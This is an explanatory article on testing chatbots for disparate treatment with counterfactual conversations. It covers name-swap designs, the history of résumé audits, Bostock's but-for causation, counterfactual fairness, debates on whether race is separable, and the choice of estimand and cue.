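# Testing conversational AI for disparate treatment with counterfactual conversations

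## What a counterfactual conversation test is

A counterfactual conversation test checks whether a chatbot treats users differently because of their race, sex, religion or another protected attribute (a characteristic for which the law, or the standard behind the test, forbids treating someone worse). The tester holds the same exchange with the chatbot two or more times and changes only what signals the attribute. Suppose a tester types: "I'm Emily Walsh. A firm in Chicago has offered me a job as a marketing manager, and I have eight years of experience. What salary should I ask for?" The tester then opens a new chat and sends the same message with the name changed to Greg Walsh. If the chatbot tells Emily to ask for $120,000 and Greg to ask for $130,000, the gap comes either from the name or from chance, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

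The cue is the text or sound that signals the attribute, in this case the name. An arm is one version of the test, and a turn is one message by the user or one reply by the assistant. Greg's chat is a counterfactual conversation because it stands in for how Emily's chat would have gone if she had signalled a different sex.

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, ran a test of this kind on four language models. They sent 80,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer and varied the candidate's sex only through the first name and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average gap across the models was $5,820, though it depends heavily on how much weight each model gets. When ranking 25 terms that a candidate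 might negotiate, the models put remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men, although the prompts contained nothing about family or preferences.

Other tests of the same design find no significant differences in treatment. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who fixed their analysis in advance and gave models applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The choice between having the model rate applicants and having it rank them had effects about as large as those of the names. A result for one task and answer format is therefore weak evidence about other tasks and formats.

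### Disparate treatment and but-for causation

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means that a neutral practice falls more heavily on one group, whatever the reason. If a letting agency's chatbot quotes Lakisha a larger deposit than Emily on otherwise identical enquiries, that is disparate treatment. If the same chatbot gives vaguer answers to any message with spelling mistakes, the practice is neutral on its face but may burden people with dyslexia or people writing in a second language, which would be disparate impact. A counterfactual test that varies only the name can detect the difference in deposits but will miss the vaguer answers, because the spelling is the same in both arms.

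Kline and Walters (2019) note in *Audits as Evidence* that employment law forbids unequal treatment whether it comes from racial animus or from statistical discrimination (using group averages to guess at an individual's traits), although economists distinguish the two.

US agencies have been retreating from disparate impact in 2026. The Education Department will treat a school policy that harms one group of students more than others as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). HR Dive reported a Justice Department opinion that the disparate impact guidelines for employment are unconstitutional. In January, the housing department proposed rescinding its disparate impact rule, which would keep the Fair Housing Act's protections but could make them harder to enforce, as Georgetown Law's *What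 HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* explains. If these changes last, federal enforcement will rely more on evidence of disparate treatment.

The leading recent ruling on what it means to treat someone differently "because of" an attribute is *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a U.S. Supreme Court case about employees who lost their jobs for being gay or transgender. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against an individual "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Court read "because of" to require but-for causation, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without the attribute. The way to test this is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." A counterfactual conversation test follows that instruction almost literally. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé,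 Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) finds the same causal idea in experiments on employers, technical definitions of algorithmic fairness and *Bostock*.

Under the ruling, the attribute need not be the only cause, or even the main one. If two cars collide because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, both mistakes are but-for causes of the collision. The Court drew on a 1971 case about a company that refused to hire mothers of young children but did hire fathers of young children. This was sex discrimination, even though the company hired many women. Similarly, a chatbot might give Emily and Greg identical advice until each mentions a toddler, then lower Emily's figure. A test that varied the name but left out the toddler would miss this difference.

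Title VII also protects individuals, so an employer cannot defend discrimination by showing that it treats men and women equally on average. In the Court's example, an employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine has broken the law twice. A tester who reports only the average gap between men and women could miss a chatbot that does something similar.

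A true generalisation does not excuse disparate treatment. In a 1978 case that the U.S. Supreme Court relied on, an employer made women pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The statistics were accurate, but the practice was unlawful because any particular woman might die as early as a man. A model that suggests lower salaries to women because women earn less on average would be making the same kind of inference.

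Disparate treatment in law must be intentional, which raises the question of what a test of software can prove in court. Philosophers also dispute whether anyone can vary race while holding everything else constant, because social norms tie it closely to names, schooling and neighbourhood.

### From paired testers to matched résumés

The method predates chatbots by decades. Enforcement of US fair-housing law has long relied on paired testers. Two people of different races, but with similar backgrounds and needs, approach the same estate agent and then compare their offers. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) traces this work from the 1980s. Galster's 1990 review of US audits found that discrimination against Black renters mostly took the form of fewer available units and poorer information, and less often outright refusal. A renter who hears about two flats cannot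 know that the previous caller heard about five, so the harm shows up only in the comparison. Researchers later ran the same comparison by telephone and in writing. In a recent written test in Toronto, Black applicants received positive responses nearly 12 percentage points less often than White applicants.

Labour economists sent paired testers to job interviews, and *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) sets out critics' objections to the results. Researchers matched the two testers on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle and trained them for days, but the testers still differed in many ways that an employer might notice. They also knew the purpose of the study and could unintentionally behave in ways that produced the result they expected. Sending people to interviews cost so much that each study used few pairs, so one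 badly matched pair could account for the whole finding.

Their solution was to send written applications instead of people, a technique British researchers had used since about 1970. They started from real résumés posted online and altered them enough to protect the owners. To find distinctive names, they used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were statistically distinctive but did not sound African-American to many people. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They typically sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly assigned an African-American-sounding name to one of each.

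They sent 4,870 résumés, half under each kind of name, and counted how many led an employer to call or e-mail about an interview.

| Résumés | Callbacks, White-sounding names | Callbacks, African-American-sounding names |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.65% | 6.45% |
| Chicago | 8.06% | 5.40% |
| Boston | 11.63% | 7.76% |
| Weaker résumés | 8.50% | 6.19% |
| Stronger résumés | 10.79% | 6.70% |

Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, about the same benefit as eight extra years of experience. Better credentials noticeably helped applicants with White-sounding names, but for the others the gain was only half a percentage point and not statistically significant. The paper notes that the study measured callbacks rather than jobs or wages, that newspaper advertisements are only one route to work, and that some employers may not have noticed the names. Still, because names were assigned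 to résumés at random, nothing else about the applicants could explain the overall gap.

### Two potential outcomes, one of them unseen

Statisticians describe such experiments in terms of potential outcomes. For every application there are two possible results: what the employer would do if the name signalled a White applicant, Y(w), and what the employer would do if it signalled a Black one, Y(b), where 1 means a callback and 0 means none. The name caused a difference if the two are unequal. But a résumé goes out under one name, so the researcher sees one of the two results and never the other. Random assignment gets round this by comparing averages (E stands for the average over applications):

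E[Y(w)] − E[Y(b)] = 0.0965 − 0.0645 = 0.032

The Black-named applicants therefore received about three fewer callbacks per hundred applications because of their names. This figure describes the market as a whole and doesn't show which employers were responsible. Kline and Walters address that question by treating each callback as depending partly on luck, such as how much time the manager had that morning. In their model, every employer has one probability of calling back a White-named applicant and another for a Black-named applicant, and the employer discriminates if the two differ.

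A single pair provides little evidence about whether an employer discriminates. An employer who ignores race and calls back two of four equally good applicants will pick the two White-named ones one time in six. An employer who does discriminate may reject all four and appear even-handed. Bertrand and Mullainathan received no callbacks from 83% of the advertisements they answered. About 8.4% of employers favoured the White-named applicants and 3.5% favoured the Black-named ones, though some cases in both groups are probably due to chance.

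### How chatbots handle sampling, turns and names

The same framework suits chatbots well, because randomness is part of how they work. Given a text, a language model calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Identical messages can therefore produce different replies.

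*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI's ChatGPT. A user asks for 5 project ideas for "ECE", an abbreviation that the chatbot sometimes takes to mean education and sometimes engineering. How often it chose each reading varied with the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference between the names disappeared. If the name had no effect, and men and women alike got education half the time, one random pair of responses in four would still show a woman receiving education projects and a man receiving engineering projects, which looks like a stereotype. Another one in four would show the reverse. Telling a real effect from such coincidences takes many repetitions.

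A tester can cheaply send a chatbot the identical message many times under each name. This is a considerable advantage over résumé tests, because an employer won't review the same application over and over.

Chatbots also differ from employers in how they retain earlier exchanges. The model typically retains nothing from one turn to the next. Each time the user writes, the software feeds it the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. A name in the first message is therefore still part of the input at the tenth turn, along with everything the assistant has written in response to it.

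Users may never type their names, but some chatbots ask for a first name at the start. ChatGPT can store facts about a user in a memory for later chats, and the most common single entry is the user's name. Users can also write a profile of themselves, which the software adds to the model's input. In October 2024, Eloundou and colleagues reported that ChatGPT had access to a name in roughly 15% of its users' chats. They found very similar patterns of gender bias whether the name was stored in memory or in a profile (a correlation of 0.97).

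A chatbot's memory can also spoil a test. Kline and Walters assume that an employer's response to one application does not depend on the names on the others. A chatbot test likewise assumes that nothing from Emily's chat carries over to Greg's, so the tester has to switch memory off or use a fresh account for each run.

### Fairness to the user and fairness to people the system ranks

Most research on algorithmic fairness has focused on third-person fairness, which is fairness to people whom a system ranks or judges for someone else, such as job applicants or borrowers. Eloundou and colleagues use the term "first-person fairness" for fairness to the user who is chatting. Bertrand and Mullainathan's design applies most directly to the third-person case, with the model in the employer's place.

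*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports a third-person test. A model grades call-centre agents, who never talk to it, from transcripts of their calls. The researchers edited the transcripts, for instance changing an agent's name from Monica to Dmitri Volkov, or "sir" to "ma'am", to see whether the grade changed. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports a first-person test. The researchers put a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before a request for advice and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. They used eight such identities, covering every combination of two ages, two sexes and two nationalities.

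Worse treatment is harder to define in first-person tests. A lower grade or a rejected loan is plainly worse, but advice comes in many forms, and some differences may suit the user. Telling Emily to ask for less money is hard to defend, but telling her to put parental leave near the top of her list might help one woman and steer another away from promotion. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge a case for some personalisation, and focus on differences in reply quality and differences that perpetuate harmful stereotypes.

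In housing advice, whether a model steers buyers by race can depend on what else the request says. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, applied the paired-tester method to seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and asked each for five zip codes to live in. They varied the buyer's stated race, the city, and the amount of detail about what the buyer wanted. When the prompt gave only the buyer's race, typically one model per city steered Black buyers towards areas with more Black residents, although more did so in Los Angeles. Adding a lifestyle preference usually increased the number of models that steered. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude sent Black buyers with a family-oriented request to majority-Black zip codes on the South Side, which often scored low on the researchers' opportunity index. White and Hispanic buyers with the same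 request were mostly sent to the North Side. In Houston, however, the extra detail removed or reversed the steering of Black buyers.

Samad and colleagues put the extra detail into a single prompt, but real users tend to reveal what they want over several messages. A different name can produce a different first reply, which may lead the user to write a different second message. After that, the two conversations may have only their opening in common, so Eloundou and colleagues tested only the first message of each stored chat.

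## What it means to change a protected attribute

A tester can change a user's name from Emily to Greg and keep her work history, her tone and the city she lives in the same. But these details might also have been different if Emily had been a man. The tester can instead change them along with the name, and the same chatbot can pass one test and fail the other.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a widely cited definition for models that make predictions about people. A prediction is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In their notation, A is the protected attribute, X is everything else on record about the person, U is the set of unrecorded background factors that the attribute does not cause, and Ŷ is the prediction. A model is counterfactually fair if the following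 holds for every x and a, every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′ of the attribute:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides concern the same person, who has features x and attribute a. The left side is the probability of prediction y for her as she is, and the right side is the probability of y if her attribute had been a′.

To calculate the right side, the analyst estimates the background factors U from the person's record, changes the attribute, recalculates every feature that the attribute influences, and gives the new features to the model. Only things that do not depend on the attribute stay the same.

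Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that uses a car's colour to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose that a car's redness equals A + U, where A is 1 for people of that race and 0 for others, and U is the driver's aggressiveness. A woman of that race drives a car with a redness of 3, so her aggressiveness is 2. If she had been of another race, she would have bought a car with a redness of 2.

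| Pricing rule | Her price | Price with her race changed and the same car | Price with her race changed and the car she would then have bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 × redness | $300 | $300 | $200 |
| $100 × (redness − A) | $200 | $300 | $200 |

An insurer that sets prices only by a car's redness doesn't use race, so changing the race on the form doesn't change the price. But it fails the test of counterfactual fairness, because it overcharges a driver whose preference for red cars has nothing to do with how she drives. An insurer that subtracts the effect of race (A) from redness charges only for aggressiveness. That rule is counterfactually fair, but changing the race on the form while keeping the same car changes the price, so neither test is a stricter version of the other.

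Ignoring race can fail with real records too. Kusner and colleagues used data on 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades. A model that left out race and sex still gave different predictions when they simulated the test scores and earlier grades students would have had if they were another race. Counterfactually fair models avoided this but were slightly less accurate, with a typical error of 0.918 or 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the attributes, including race and sex. These results assume that the causal model of race, knowledge and grades is correct. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that data can never fully confirm such a model, because many different models fit the same observations.

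Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also gives every group the same distribution of predictions. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. Kusner and colleagues had shown that the distributions are equal when the analyst can work out the background factors exactly from the record, but not necessarily otherwise. Either way, counterfactual fairness is a very different requirement from giving the same response when only a name changes.

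Research on language models often cites the definition and then tests for that indifference. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the formula and then constructs pairs of prompts, x = T(C, a) and x′ = T(C, a′), with the same template T and content C, so that only the words expressing race or gender differ. It describes a 2019 study by Garg and others that did much the same with online comments, penalising a toxicity classifier if swapping the word for a group changed its output. Both tests correspond to the column with the same car in the insurance example.

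The substitution makes practical sense because a tester applying the original definition to a chat would need to know what Emily would have typed if she had been a man, which requires a causal model of her life. Demir and colleagues also improve on a plain swap by labelling each of their roughly 2,500 pairs by whether the attribute should affect the answer. But a chatbot that passes a name swap may not be counterfactually fair as the formula defines it, because it could still give worse answers to a way of writing that is more common among women.

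### The argument that race is not separable

The insurance example treats race and the car as two distinct things, one of which influences the other. Several philosophers and legal scholars think that this is the wrong picture of race, and that causal models of discrimination fail because of it. Mossé and colleagues, who reject the conclusion, set out the argument roughly like this:

1. Someone suffers direct racial discrimination only if she receives worse treatment than others and her race causes it.
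2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is possible to change race separately from the other variables in the model.
3. Race is a social construction. Names, schooling, neighbourhood and the like are part of what it is, so nobody can change it separately from them.
4. Therefore, causal models cannot capture racial discrimination.

The technical name for this separability is modularity. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) explains it with a case from the 1970s. The University of California, Berkeley accepted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and only 35% of the women. The gap disappeared within departments. It arose because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. The usual causal diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department, which also affects admission.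 To find the effect of sex alone, the analyst imagines making everyone apply to the maths department and then changing the sex on each form. This works only if changing one part of the diagram leaves the rest unchanged.

Some pairs of variables cannot meet that condition. Nobody can turn a crimson ball blue and leave it crimson, because being crimson is a way of being red, not an effect of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex has the same kind of relationship to many of its supposed effects. A modular diagram has to represent "sex-on-its-own" as a bodily trait that causes social facts outside the body. They think that many of those social facts are part of what sex is as a social status. Without them, sex would be a physical feature comparable to having size 8 feet. Treating people worse for the size of their feet would be irrational or mean, but it would lack what makes sex discrimination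 a distinctive wrong. An analyst who isolates that physical feature has therefore not isolated what people object to in sex discrimination.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that résumé tests, which change only the applicant's name, do not settle what it means to change someone's race. She accepts that researchers can get round the practical difficulty of changing it, as the comedian Eddie Murphy did by wearing white make-up in a 1984 television sketch. She objects to the theory behind the comparison, which requires two people who are identical except for race and so reduces race to outward signs such as skin colour or a name. In her view, those signs matter only because of slavery, segregation and the institutions that followed, and the same history affects how people interpret everything else about the person.

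She also argues that discrimination is a thick ethical concept rather than a purely causal one. A thick concept both describes and evaluates an action, as "cruel" does. In her view, deciding whether an act is discriminatory therefore requires an account of what the racial categories are and a moral theory of fair treatment given those categories.

### Replies to the argument

One popular reply is to deny premise 1, that a person's race itself has to cause the worse treatment. Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study the effect of *perceived* race. A researcher can't change an applicant's race but can change what the employer believes about it. The idea suits chatbots because a model receives only text.

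In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) respond that perceived race is no easier to separate than race itself. They imagine a society that believes in witches. A researcher shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a stick, sometimes with a pointed hat and warts and sometimes without. The movements are the same, but people who see the hat and warts see a witch casting a spell, while the others see a woman talking to herself. They also cite a 1996 study in which people were more likely to interpret a push as violent when they thought the person pushing was Black.

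The same problem affects attempts to make two people equal on paper. Suppose a prosecutor reads two files, one for a Black arrestee and one for a white arrestee, and both list an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. That location is expected for the Black arrestee but surprising for the white one. Equal arrest records raise a similar problem, because Black Americans face a higher risk of arrest to begin with. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that if prosecutors charge white arrestees more often than Black arrestees with the same record, we can't call this discrimination until we decide whether prosecutors may take unequal policing into account.

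They do not conclude that tests of discrimination are impossible. If a prosecutor charges people more often under one name than another, and nothing else in the files differs, the name caused the difference. The result doesn't establish that the two files deserved the same treatment, so the tester has to argue for that separately.

Other replies accept that race is a social construction but reject premise 3's claim that this makes it inseparable. Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, list the impossibility of manipulating race as the first problem for causal research on it. Their solution, which dates from 2016, is to treat race as a bundle of parts, or "sticks". A researcher cannot change the whole bundle but can change one stick, such as a name or a neighbourhood. In their account, racial discrimination occurs if any stick causes worse treatment.

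Kohler-Hausmann has objected that if race is a bundle of traits, changing one of them, such as a name, can alter the bundle itself. If researchers flooded a city with applications from men called Jamal, recruiters might change their minds about how common the name is among Black people, and the name would no longer signal race in the same way. Mossé and colleagues think most studies are too small for this to matter. Test chats are even less likely to have this effect, because no recruiter reads them.

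Weinberger (2022), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, treats names as signals of race and not as parts of it, so a researcher can change the signal without changing race. Mossé and colleagues object that he would have to treat schooling, class and social subordination the same way, which would reduce race to little more than appearance and ancestry. But some people already hold this narrower view of race, and they can reject premise 3.

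Mossé and colleagues accept that names may be part of race, but they deny premise 2, or at least the assumption behind it that race and its parts must all appear in the same model. For example, a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson ball. The cause is the ball being red in a simple model and crimson in a more detailed one. Both models are correct, and they are consistent because every change from a shade of red to a shade of blue has the same effect on the bird. A problem arises only if "red" and "crimson" are separate causes in one model. Similarly, race can be a cause in a simple model while names, schooling and neighbourhood are causes in a detailed one, with a rule that links the two models.

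Whether the effect of changing a cue matches the effect of changing the attribute it signals is partly an empirical question. Changing an applicant's university from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, may affect their chances differently from changing their name from Greg to Jamal. If it does, the effect of a name is a poor guide to the effect of race. Chatbot testers face the same problem, because different cues for one group can produce different results.

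This reply answers the objection to causal models, but testers still have to choose which features to change along with the attribute. The justices in *Bostock* disagreed about this choice. The employer had fired a man who was attracted to men. The majority compared him with a woman who was attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept. The dissenters compared him with a woman who was attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides changed the employee's sex, but the majority held constant the sex he was attracted to, while the dissenters held constant his being gay. A tester told to change one thing at a time could therefore make either comparison.

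Clothing raises the same question. A researcher could send a man and a woman to job interviews in identical skirts and make-up. This holds clothing fixed but compares a man who breaks the norms of dress with a woman who follows them. Mossé and colleagues accept this comparison if the researcher can explain why the two deserve equal treatment.

They also distinguish the effect of belonging to a category from the effect of the norms that define it. A girl called Oona is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether she could watch it if she were an adult, or whether she could if society had different rules for children. A counterfactual conversation addresses only the first kind of question, because it compares different users in society as it is.

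### All-else-equal and within-group effects

*Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) turns the choice of comparison into a set of formulas. Leavitt thinks both sides of the debate wrongly assume that a causal effect of race has to hold everything else equal. He argues that holding everything else equal is a choice of estimand, the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate, and that other estimands are just as compatible with a sound experiment. Researchers usually defend the practice as a requirement of sound inference, which he says confuses choosing an estimand with finding a design that can estimate it.

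His opening example is a 2010 study of French employers by Adida and others, which compared applicants of Senegalese origin and varied only the religion that the résumé signalled. Fewer employers responded positively to the Muslim applicant. Fixing the country of origin isolated the effect of religion, but public debate in France is about how Muslims of North African origin are treated compared with Christians of European origin. Senegalese Muslims and Senegalese Christians are both untypical of the groups in that debate. To study how employers treat "Muslims" as the French public pictures them, a researcher would let origin and language vary as well.

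In Leavitt's notation, z is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and v is a profile of other features, such as neighbourhood and criminal record. The response of decision-maker i to a given person is yᵢ(z, v). The all-else-equal effect compares two people with the same profile and then averages over profiles, using a single set of weights ρ for both groups:

All-else-equal effect = average over i of Σᵥ [yᵢ(1, v) − yᵢ(0, v)] ρ(v)

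The within-group effect, which Leavitt calls the all-else-within-race effect, gives each group its own weights. Here q₁(v) is how common profile v is in one group and q₀(v) is how common it is in the other:

Within-group effect = average over i of [Σᵥ yᵢ(1, v) q₁(v) − Σᵥ yᵢ(0, v) q₀(v)]

For the prosecutor, the all-else-equal effect might compare a Black arrestee with a white arrestee, both in Brownsville. The within-group effect would mostly compare a Black arrestee in Brownsville with a white arrestee somewhere like the Upper East Side, a rich and largely white part of Manhattan. Both are causal effects because both concern how the same prosecutor would respond to different files. They are also well defined even if neighbourhood is part of the social meaning of race. Leavitt takes racial group membership to depend on real or presumed descent, so a white arrestee in Brownsville is unusual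 but still white.

There are many options between these two extremes, in which a researcher holds some traits fixed and lets others vary. A study of police violence might hold fixed whether a civilian is carrying a weapon, since this can justify force, and let dress and neighbourhood vary by race, since neither can justify force. Research on health care already does this. A 2002 report by the US Institute of Medicine excluded differences due to clinical need and patients' preferences from its definition of a racial disparity. Later studies therefore held health fixed and let income differ between Black and white patients as it does in life.

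One experiment can estimate all of these effects, but the researcher has to assign files to prosecutors at random and include every combination of race and profile that matters to the estimand. Random assignment prevents prosecutors who charge more people from also tending to receive more of the files marked Black. Those files can have long criminal records more often than the others, because the researcher can correct the weights afterwards. Chatbot testers can easily meet these conditions, since they can send every combination to the same model.

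Leavitt shows how much the choice can matter by reanalysing an experiment that Zárate and others published in 2024. Hispanic adults in the United States listened to a campaign speech and rated the candidate from 0 to 1. The candidate was either Josh Martin, described as White, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. The speech was entirely in English or included two sentences in Spanish, spoken with either an American or a native accent. One actor recorded every version.

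To set the weights, Leavitt used the 126 candidates for the House of Representatives who aired advertisements in Spanish between 2010 and 2018. Nearly all the Anglo candidates had an American accent, and most of the Hispanic candidates had a native one. He compared the two Spanish versions of the speech:

| Candidate | Average rating, American accent | Average rating, native accent | Share of real candidates with a native accent |
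|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo | 0.49 | 0.63 | 4% |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 | 83% |

Among both groups of real candidates together, 52% had a native accent. The two effects then work out as follows:

All-else-equal effect ≈ 0.48 × (0.49 − 0.49) + 0.52 × (0.62 − 0.63) ≈ −0.01

Within-group effect ≈ (0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62) − (0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63) ≈ 0.10

The 95% confidence interval for the all-else-equal effect runs from −0.05 to 0.03, so there is no sign of a preference for Hispanic candidates. The interval for the within-group effect runs from 0.04 to 0.15, which indicates a clear preference. Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates who speak the way Hispanic candidates typically speak.

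The ratings also fit a simpler description, that listeners preferred native Spanish no matter who spoke it. An Anglo candidate with a native accent did as well as a Hispanic one. Whether this counts as an ethnic preference depends on whether a native accent is part of being Hispanic, which the experiment cannot settle.

The distinction between within-group and all-else-equal effects matters legally. A rule that ignores race can still produce a within-group effect if it penalises something more common in one group. US law would normally treat such a rule as disparate impact. The all-else-equal effect is closer to disparate treatment, so a tester who reports a within-group effect as disparate treatment claims too much.

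Leavitt also considers studies in which the researcher controls only a cue, such as a name, and the audience infers the rest. The researcher then only partly controls the estimand. In a separate survey, people rated the name Josué as much more foreign than White-sounding names, and as somewhat more working-class and less Republican. Changing the name may therefore change several impressions at once, even if every other word stays the same.

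To estimate the effect of perceived race, he divided the effect of the name and label on ratings by their effect on the share of listeners who thought the candidate was Hispanic. In English, listeners favoured a candidate they thought was Hispanic by 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.20). In Spanish, they showed no detectable preference, but the accent made this result harder to interpret. When Josh Martin spoke Spanish with a native accent, 35% of listeners thought he was Hispanic, compared with 8% when he spoke English.

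Similarly, a tester who changes Emily to Lakisha in a chatbot conversation may also change other things the model associates with the name, such as age, income or place. With all else equal, the swap measures the effect of the name, which is the effect of race only if the name signals nothing else that affects the reply.

### Which features of a user to hold fixed

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot gives Lakisha worse salary advice than Emily. Besides the name, the two users might differ in dialect, neighbourhood, politeness and how readily they push back on an answer. What the test measures depends on which of these features the tester changes along with the name.

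| Feature | Question if the tester holds it fixed | Question if it moves with race |
|---|---|---|
| Name | How much do replies vary by chance? | Does the chatbot respond to the race that the name signals? |
| Dialect | Do the two get equal advice when they write alike? | Do Black users get equal advice when they write as they usually do? |
| Neighbourhood | Do the two get equal advice if they live in the same place? | Does the chatbot's response to an address leave Black users worse off? |
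| Politeness | Do equally polite requests get equal advice? | Does the chatbot's response to tone leave one group worse off? |
| Persistence | Do the two get equal advice if they push back under the same conditions? | Does one group end up with worse advice because its members push back less? |

To test for disparate treatment, the tester should change the name and hold the other four fixed. If the advice differs, the name itself is affecting it. The tester should repeat this in more than one dialect and neighbourhood, because one name may fit a particular setting better than the other. If the message gives an address in a rich white suburb, for example, Emily seems typical of the area and Lakisha seems an exception, so the result may not hold for most Black users.

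A test of how well the chatbot serves Black users in general should let dialect vary with race. The share of Lakisha's and of Emily's messages written in African American English should match how often people in each group write that way to a chatbot. Writing all of Lakisha's messages that way and none of Emily's would not do this, because many Black users write to chatbots in standard English.

Whether the tester should hold neighbourhood fixed depends on the request. If someone asks what rent to offer for a flat, the right answer varies by area, so the tester should hold the area fixed even when dialect changes. The result is one of Leavitt's mixtures. Neighbourhood matters much less to what salary a marketing manager should ask for within the same city, so the tester can let it change with race, because a lower figure for an address in a Black neighbourhood would be part of the disparate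 treatment being tested for.

Politeness should stay fixed unless the tester has data on how the groups actually write. Suppose a chatbot recommends $120,000 in reply to direct messages and $116,000 in reply to hesitant ones, whatever the name. If 60% of one group's messages are hesitant and 30% of the other's, the all-else-equal effect is zero and the within-group effect is $1,200. The $1,200 depends on those percentages, so a tester who guesses them is measuring a stereotype of the users along with the chatbot's behaviour. Leavitt notes that separate figures for each feature are not enough, because the weights have to reflect how features occur together within a group.

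The tester doesn't have to settle on one estimand before collecting replies. Combining two names, two dialects, two neighbourhoods and two levels of politeness in every possible way gives 16 versions of a message. With enough replies to each, the tester can calculate the all-else-equal effect, the within-group effect and any mixture from the same data, and readers can see whether the finding depends on the choice of estimand.

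Persistence is harder, because it depends partly on what the chatbot has already said. If Lakisha sends ten messages and Emily sends four, Lakisha may be more stubborn, or the chatbot may have given her vaguer answers. Forcing both to send four messages would hide the vagueness. For a test of disparate treatment, it is better to give both users the same rule for when to push back, such as whenever a reply contains no figure, and let the number of messages differ. The extra messages are then part of the total effect of the name, though not of its direct effect on any one reply.

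## Signalling identity with names, statements and personas

Since a chatbot receives only text, a tester has to signal the user's race or sex in that text. Most studies use one kind of cue and report the result as the effect of race or sex. But the effect can vary in size, and sometimes in direction, between cues for the same group.

### Five ways to insert a cue

| Cue | Example | Where the tester puts it |
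|---|---|---|
| Name in memory | "User name is Tyrone" | In a stored note that comes before the user's message |
| Name in the text | "My name is Tyrone." | In the user's own message |
| Stated identity | "I am Black." | In the user's own message |
| Stored persona | "User is a Black male" | In a stored note that comes before the user's message |
| Past conversation | An earlier chat about converting a Cadillac to electric power | Before the test question, as earlier turns |

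Testers often put stored notes in the system prompt, which is text that the software places before the conversation and users normally don't see. To signal identity through a past conversation, they take a real chat by someone whose race and sex are on record and add the test question at the end, as if the same person had written it.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues to a user's identity on seven models. The cues were names and stated identities, each placed in either the system prompt or the user's message, and past conversations written by either people or language models. The 1,666 questions covered medical, legal and salary advice, political writing, medical claims and disputes from Reddit. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered "yes" to a health question when the user had a man's name and "no" when the user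 had a woman's name. When users stated their gender in the message, men and women both got "no", and with past conversations both got "yes".

For each cue, the researchers made 24 comparisons, testing eight sets of questions for differences by age, gender and race. Differences between groups were significant in one comparison when the cue was a name in the system prompt, nine when it was past conversations written by people, and 20 when it was an identity stated by the user. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat a stated identity as a request for tailored advice, and that text closer to the question has more influence. However, they cite an earlier study by Neumann and others that found more bias when the information was in the system prompt, so the effect of position is unsettled.

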